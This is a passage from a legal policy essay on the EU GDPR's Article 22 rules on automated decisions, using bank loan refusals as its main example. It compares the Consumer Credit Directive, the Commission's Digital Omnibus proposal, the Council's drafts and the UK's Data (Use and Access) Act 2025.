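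### What the SCHUFA test and a log can repair

The SCHUFA judgment partly solves this problem, because a score is itself an automated decision if the clerks draw strongly on it. The Court was dealing with a score bought from an agency, but it would make little sense to treat a bank more leniently for producing its own. Under this test, the 1,000 people in the rubber-stamping example therefore do not have to show that each clerk's work was meaningless.

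The right to contest does not cover an applicant whose clerk really weighed her case, because the score did not determine the result. Palmiotto points out that the SCHUFA case was clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, and expects it to be harder in other cases to establish whether the score determined the result. Whether the right applies can also change without anyone noticing. If clerks come to defer more to the score over six months, later applicants gain a right that earlier ones lacked, and nobody has a reason to tell them.

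Another reply is to log every transfer of control. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that it is unclear how much human involvement Article 22 requires, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The bank's log for the two applicants with 370 points might contain the following entries.

| | Tuesday's application | Sunday's application |
|---|---|---|
| Why the software referred the file | Score between 360 and 419 | Score between 360 and 419 |
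| Whether control changed again | No | Yes, because 200 files were waiting |
| Who decided | A clerk | The software |
| What the clerk opened | The score summary, for 40 seconds | Nothing |
| Reason recorded | "Score too low" | Score below 390 |

Without the log, the bank might tell both applicants that it refers borderline cases to its staff. The log lets the second applicant prove that no human decided his case. The first can argue that spending 40 seconds on a score summary is not meaningful involvement, which could bring her refusal back within Article 22. A log like this also supports tracing because it records who was responsible at each point.

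Time stamps can mislead, since a clerk may leave a file open during lunch. The bank holds the log, so an applicant may need a regulator or a court to obtain it. Even a perfect log would only show which applicants have the right to contest. If the clerk had spent twenty minutes on every document, the log would be good evidence that the applicant could not invoke Article 22(3), even though the bill was not hers.

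### A right to review, however much the software did

Lawmakers could instead give people a right to a review whenever software played a part, as the EU has done for consumer loans. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", and does not include the word "solely". The consumer can then obtain human intervention from the lender, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to state a view, and the right to request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

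Under this rule, the right does not depend on whether the applicants with 370 points applied on Tuesday or on Sunday, or on whether the clerk opened the payslips. All 2,500 refused applicants in the original example have the right, and they do not have to find out first who was in control. The lender must also tell them, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

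The right still depends on some automation, so it would not cover a decision that a loan officer made entirely on paper. Article 18 also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the clerk who refused the loan. National lawmakers should add this requirement, because a clerk who has already refused a loan has a reason to defend that decision.

The software has already influenced these cases by placing the applicant in the doubtful group and showing the clerk a score. This answers an objection banks may raise, that customers have never had a general right to a second opinion on a loan officer's judgment. The extra work also looks modest. For a bank that handles 10,000 applications, extending the right from 1,500 people to 2,500 adds 50 reviews a month if 5% of refused applicants contest the result, as the German parliamentary committee assumed for its scoring law. Those reviews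 would take 12.5 hours at the committee's 15 minutes each, or 50 hours at a more realistic hour each.

Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Germany began applying them on that date (Verbraucherzentrale NRW, *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*). In Spain, the new guarantees were not yet in force in October, when the Commission gave the country two months to adapt its law (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo*, 2026). Until Spain passes that law, an applicant in Madrid may be unable to get a review that an applicant in Cologne can get, even if the same software and the same kind of clerk assessed both.

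This is the best of the three replies, because it removes the bank's incentive to add a reviewer and means the applicant does not have to argue about what the reviewer did. But the directive covers only consumer credit. Job applicants still depend on Article 22, while drivers get similar protection from the Platform Work Directive's rule on decisions "taken or supported" by software. A right to review also does not replace the prohibition in Article 22(1), so the bank still needs an exception for its 1,500 automatic refusals, even if nobody complains.

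### Taking over and challenging

Methnani and colleagues apply their proposal to the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched in the United States with a lending system from the bank Goldman Sachs. Customers complained that the system gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. When customers appealed, staff repeatedly told them that an algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. Apple's policy also made them wait six months before appealing. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals.

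Methnani and colleagues argue that Apple should have assigned someone who could inspect the system, explain each result and take control if the system was biased. They reject constant human supervision of every application as too labour-intensive. Their diagnosis is convincing, but much of their remedy is a competent complaints department, which Apple could have set up without changing how autonomous the software was. Apple could also have given employees full power to take over the system and still made customers wait six months.

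The operator's power to take over and the affected person's power to challenge serve different purposes. A bank's risk manager can halt every automatic refusal within minutes, for the bank's own reasons, and owes no applicant an answer. An applicant cannot stop her own refusal from taking effect, but Article 22(3) lets her demand human intervention in her case, even when the software has reported no problem and no employee would otherwise have stepped in.

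Recent AI systems make it much easier for operators to take over. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026) describes a planner built on language models that lets operators adjust the robots' autonomy and change their objectives mid-task in ordinary language. A bank manager with a similar tool could type "send all refusals to staff until Friday". That may be a sensible precaution, but under Article 22 it could also suspend the right to contest for everyone refused that week, and they would have no say in this.

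The operator's power matters most when nobody can undo the harm. Rotterdam's fire department uses robots to explore and extinguish fires that are too dangerous for firefighters, according to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024). Unlike a loan applicant, whose case a bank can reopen the next day, a person trapped in a fire cannot contest the robot's choice of which room to search first and depends entirely on the operator.

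For decisions that can wait, designers could connect the two powers. Robotics researchers classify transfers of control by whether the operator or the machine starts them, and a system could let the affected person start one too. When the applicant contests a refusal, the bank's software would no longer be allowed to decide her case, and a clerk who had not handled it before would receive the file with her objection and her tenancy agreement. Without those documents, the clerk would take over without knowing enough to decide, like the driver who was looking at a phone when the car returned control.

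## The rewriting of Article 22 in the EU and the United Kingdom

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The package has not become law and is separate from the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules.

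### From a right to a list of permitted cases

Article 22 currently begins with the data subject's right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with serious effects, and its second paragraph sets out three exceptions. The Commission would merge the two paragraphs, so that such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft dated 21 May, contains the Commission's wording and the changes that governments wanted.

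This changes little logically, because a rule that permits something in only three cases prohibits it in all others. The CJEU already reads the current article as a prohibition in principle. The new wording would make this clearer, since nobody could interpret it as a right that applies only once an applicant invokes it.

The wording could still matter in borderline cases. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, but a judge would have less reason to do so if the same three cases became the ordinary conditions for using software. European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions (EDRi, 2026). This describes the emphasis fairly but gives too little weight to the words "only where", which would still make an automated refusal unlawful if none of the three cases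 applied.

### One loan decision under both tests

The Commission's more important change is to allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Nišević and colleagues read the current Article 22 strictly, as requiring a bank to explain why it could not have clerks decide instead.

If a clerk needs 20 minutes per application and works 150 hours a month, the bank with 10,000 loan applications a month would need about 22 clerks to decide them all by hand. That would be expensive but possible, so a regulator could say that automated refusals are not necessary. The bank would then have to argue that clerks are too slow or make more mistakes. Under the Commission's clause, it would not have to make this argument, because automated refusals could count as necessary even if clerks could decide the applications.

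| What the bank must show | Today, on the strict reading | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| It needs to assess applicants before it lends | Yes | Yes |
| Clerks could not do the job as effectively | Yes | No |
| No less intrusive software would work equally well | Yes | Yes, according to recital 38 |

The last row would still restrict the bank's choice of software. If one model uses the application form and the credit record, and another also uses two years of account transactions but is no more accurate, the bank should use the first. However, the proposal puts this duty in a recital, so it would guide the interpretation of "necessary" without creating a separate obligation.

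A credit agency would gain less than a bank. It would no longer have to explain why people could not calculate its scores, but it would still have to show that its score is necessary for a contract between the applicant and someone else. That is hard to show when a bank can assess applicants with its own software.

### More rights to contest, fewer human decisions

The Commission's proposal replaces only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leaves paragraph 3 as it is, so an applicant refused by software under the contract exception could still contest the refusal.

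More people might even gain this right. If the bank in the earlier example with two cut-offs replaced its clerks with software, the 1,000 applicants whom the clerks refused would gain it, so all 2,500 refused applicants would have it.

But far fewer people would have a human look at their file. The clerks in that example read 2,500 applications. If 5% of the 1,500 people refused by software contested the result, staff would read another 75, making 2,575. Without clerks, and with the same number of refusals and the same share of challenges, staff would read 125. The other 2,375 refused applicants could have contested but did not, so nobody would read their files. This is the most serious objection to the contract clause, because the right to contest depends on the person noticing a mistake and having the time to complain, while a clerk reads the file whether or not the person complains.

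Other parts of the package affect how much people would know before contesting a decision. The Commission wants to excuse some controllers from informing people about processing where there are reasonable grounds to assume that those people already have the information. Neither the Commission's text nor the May draft would excuse a controller that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22(1), so the bank would still have to tell applicants about its software.

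The Commission also wants to let controllers refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The May draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention". Neither wording should allow a controller to refuse or charge an applicant who asks why software rejected her, because the CJEU held in Dun & Bradstreet that the explanation exists to help people contest decisions. A driver who requests trip records for a pay claim is more likely to be refused or charged under the Commission's version.

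### The arguments about legal certainty

The Commission presents the new Article 22 as a clarification. Its recital gives "greater legal certainty" as the aim, and a Council of the EU note records the Commission's assurance that the package is not meant to weaken protection. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, repeated in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

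The argument for legal certainty is strongest for the contract exception. Today, an automated refusal can oddly be lawful at one bank and unlawful at another with the same software, because the second has enough clerks to make the decisions. A bank also cannot know in advance how slow or expensive human decisions must be before a regulator accepts automation.

However, the SCHUFA and Uber cases were mostly about what counts as a decision and what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the Commission's new paragraph defines neither. A company whose employees approve whatever the software recommends would be as unsure as before whether Article 22 applies to it.

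In February, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted Joint Opinion 2/2026, which argued for keeping the prohibition. Their opinion carries weight because they have to enforce whatever text emerges. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, wanted any change to clarify obligations while keeping a high level of protection. A legislator could do both by writing the CJEU's "prohibition in principle" into Article 22 and adding a test for human involvement, which would clarify more than the Commission's list does.

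EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first fear seems well founded for high-volume decisions, given the cost of 22 clerks. The second depends less on the new wording, because the Commission keeps the duty to provide human intervention. But a bank that had dismissed its clerks might have few people left competent to reconsider a loan.

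Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), also attached great importance to keeping human oversight of automated decisions about contracts. It recommended adding rules to the new Article 22 to protect fundamental rights effectively and prevent discrimination. These rules would address a weakness that clerks share with software, since clerks who apply a biased lending policy would not help the people it disadvantages.

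The privacy group noyb mainly criticizes another part of the package, on the use of personal data for AI. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the governments' October text would let companies process almost any personal data "in the context of AI" on the basis of their own legitimate interests. It also objects that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. This objection applies equally to Article 22, where an assessment could have estimated how many human decisions the contract clause would replace.

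The AI clause would not by itself authorise automated refusals, because legitimate interest is not one of the three cases in which Article 22 allows solely automated decisions, in either the current text or the Commission's proposal. A bank that relied on legitimate interest to train a credit model on old customer data would still need one of those cases to apply before it could use the model to refuse credit without human involvement.

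### How the Council changed the text

The Council of the EU's first full draft on the GDPR, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22 and the proposed new definition of personal data. EDRi welcomed this, and wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that policymakers were listening to critics. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat from the GDPR changes a step in entirely the wrong direction.

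By May the Council was proposing its own version of Article 22, which restored the data subject's right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* noted the same change in recital 38. The draft listed the three exceptions directly after the right. Its second paragraph kept the current safeguards, including the right to contest, for decisions based on contract or consent.

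The recital in the May draft also kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the controller from using software alone. This would have combined the old opening with much of the Commission's new approach to necessity. A bank could have argued that the recital freed it from comparing its software with clerks, and an applicant could have replied that a recital cannot widen an exception. Only the wording of the exception itself could settle the question clearly.

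Like the present article, the May draft did not extend these safeguards to decisions authorised by statute. Adding them would have placed no new obligations on the governments, since the SCHUFA judgment already requires them, and a taxpayer could then have found them in the article itself instead of in a judgment about credit scores.

Negotiations continued for another five months. By June, the Council had prepared a document for a negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). After Ireland took over the presidency, ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). They agreed on a position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*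 (Rudl, 2026). Germany objected, among other things, to the lack of a prior impact assessment.

The agreed mandate is the 179-page document ST 14756/26. It supersedes the May draft, so that draft's wording of Article 22 does not show what the governments finally agreed. White's overview covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention automated decisions. The mandate sets out what the Council will ask for in talks with Parliament and does not bind banks or courts. Both sides can still trade one provision for another.

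### Where Parliament stands

The European Parliament had no position in early December 2026. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scores by their effect on privacy. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, as weakening privacy. Those ratings come from a campaign group on one side of the debate, but the number of amendments suggests that agreement will take time.

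Rudl gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position, and McGrath hoped for the first quarter of the year. Kai Zenner, head of EPP member Axel Voss's office, expected the parliamentary negotiations to continue past February. According to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, the negotiations have since paused because of divisions inside the EPP. In March, EU heads of government called for progress on simplification before the end of 2026, which is no longer realistic for this part of the package.

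Once Parliament has a position, its negotiators will meet those of the Council and the Commission in talks called a trilogue. If they agree on a text, Parliament and the Council must each formally adopt it, and the EU must publish it in its Official Journal. The regulation could then amend the GDPR without national laws to implement it. Until then, the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies, as the CJEU has interpreted it, and a bank cannot defend an automated refusal by citing the Commission's proposal.

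### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025. Its provisions replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. They generally allow a controller to make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if it offers certain safeguards, whereas the EU's Article 22 generally prohibits such decisions.

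To fully automate a loan decision, a bank in Manchester therefore does not need the applicant's consent, a statute or proof that automation is necessary for the loan. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data, and may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in assessing credit risk. The Act excludes one basis for solely automated decisions of this kind, a new list of "recognised" legitimate interests such as detecting crime.

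Sensitive data remain under a stricter rule. If the decision relies even partly on the applicant's health records, for example, the bank needs her explicit consent. Without it, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The UK has thus kept something like the EU's prohibition, but only for these data.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the controller must give people information about automated decisions taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. These duties apply whatever legal ground allowed the controller to automate, so someone refused a benefit by software under a statute has the same right to contest as someone refused a loan.

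The main loss in the UK is the protection that applies before a decision. In the EU, an applicant can argue that no exception allowed software to decide her case. In the UK, if her data are not sensitive and the bank offers the safeguards, she can usually only challenge the result afterwards. The 2,375 people in the earlier example who did not complain would get only information from those safeguards.

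| | EU, Article 22 today | Commission's proposal | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted only in three cases | Permitted, except for restrictions mainly on sensitive data |
| Contract decision that a clerk could also make | Not necessary on the strict reading | Software allowed | Software allowed, with no test of necessity for ordinary data |
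| Who can contest under the article itself | People subject to decisions based on contract or consent | The same | People subject to any significant solely automated decision |
| Test for human involvement | In case law and guidelines | In case law and guidelines | Partly in the statute |

The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This should help an applicant show that a decision was solely automated if a clerk merely read out a credit score, because the score largely determined the result. But the Act does not state how much authority, time or information the clerk needs for their involvement to be meaningful.

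Ministers can fill this gap by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. These could bring useful certainty, for instance by ruling out a review in which the employee cannot change the result. But if a regulation accepted a brief check of a score summary as meaningful, people refused after such a check could no longer contest the decision under Article 22C. The power therefore deserves close scrutiny, even though the Act keeps the right to contest.

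In its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, committed to updating its guidance on automated decisions and profiling and to developing a statutory code of practice. The guidance matters more than it would under the EU's rules, because the protection of a UK applicant with ordinary data now depends almost entirely on how human involvement is defined. British courts may consider the CJEU's judgments on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU delivered both after the UK left the EU.

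A bank that also lends to people in Ireland must still comply with the EU's GDPR for those customers. It could use the same software in Manchester and Dublin, but in Dublin it would have to prove that one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies before using the software to refuse anyone a loan.
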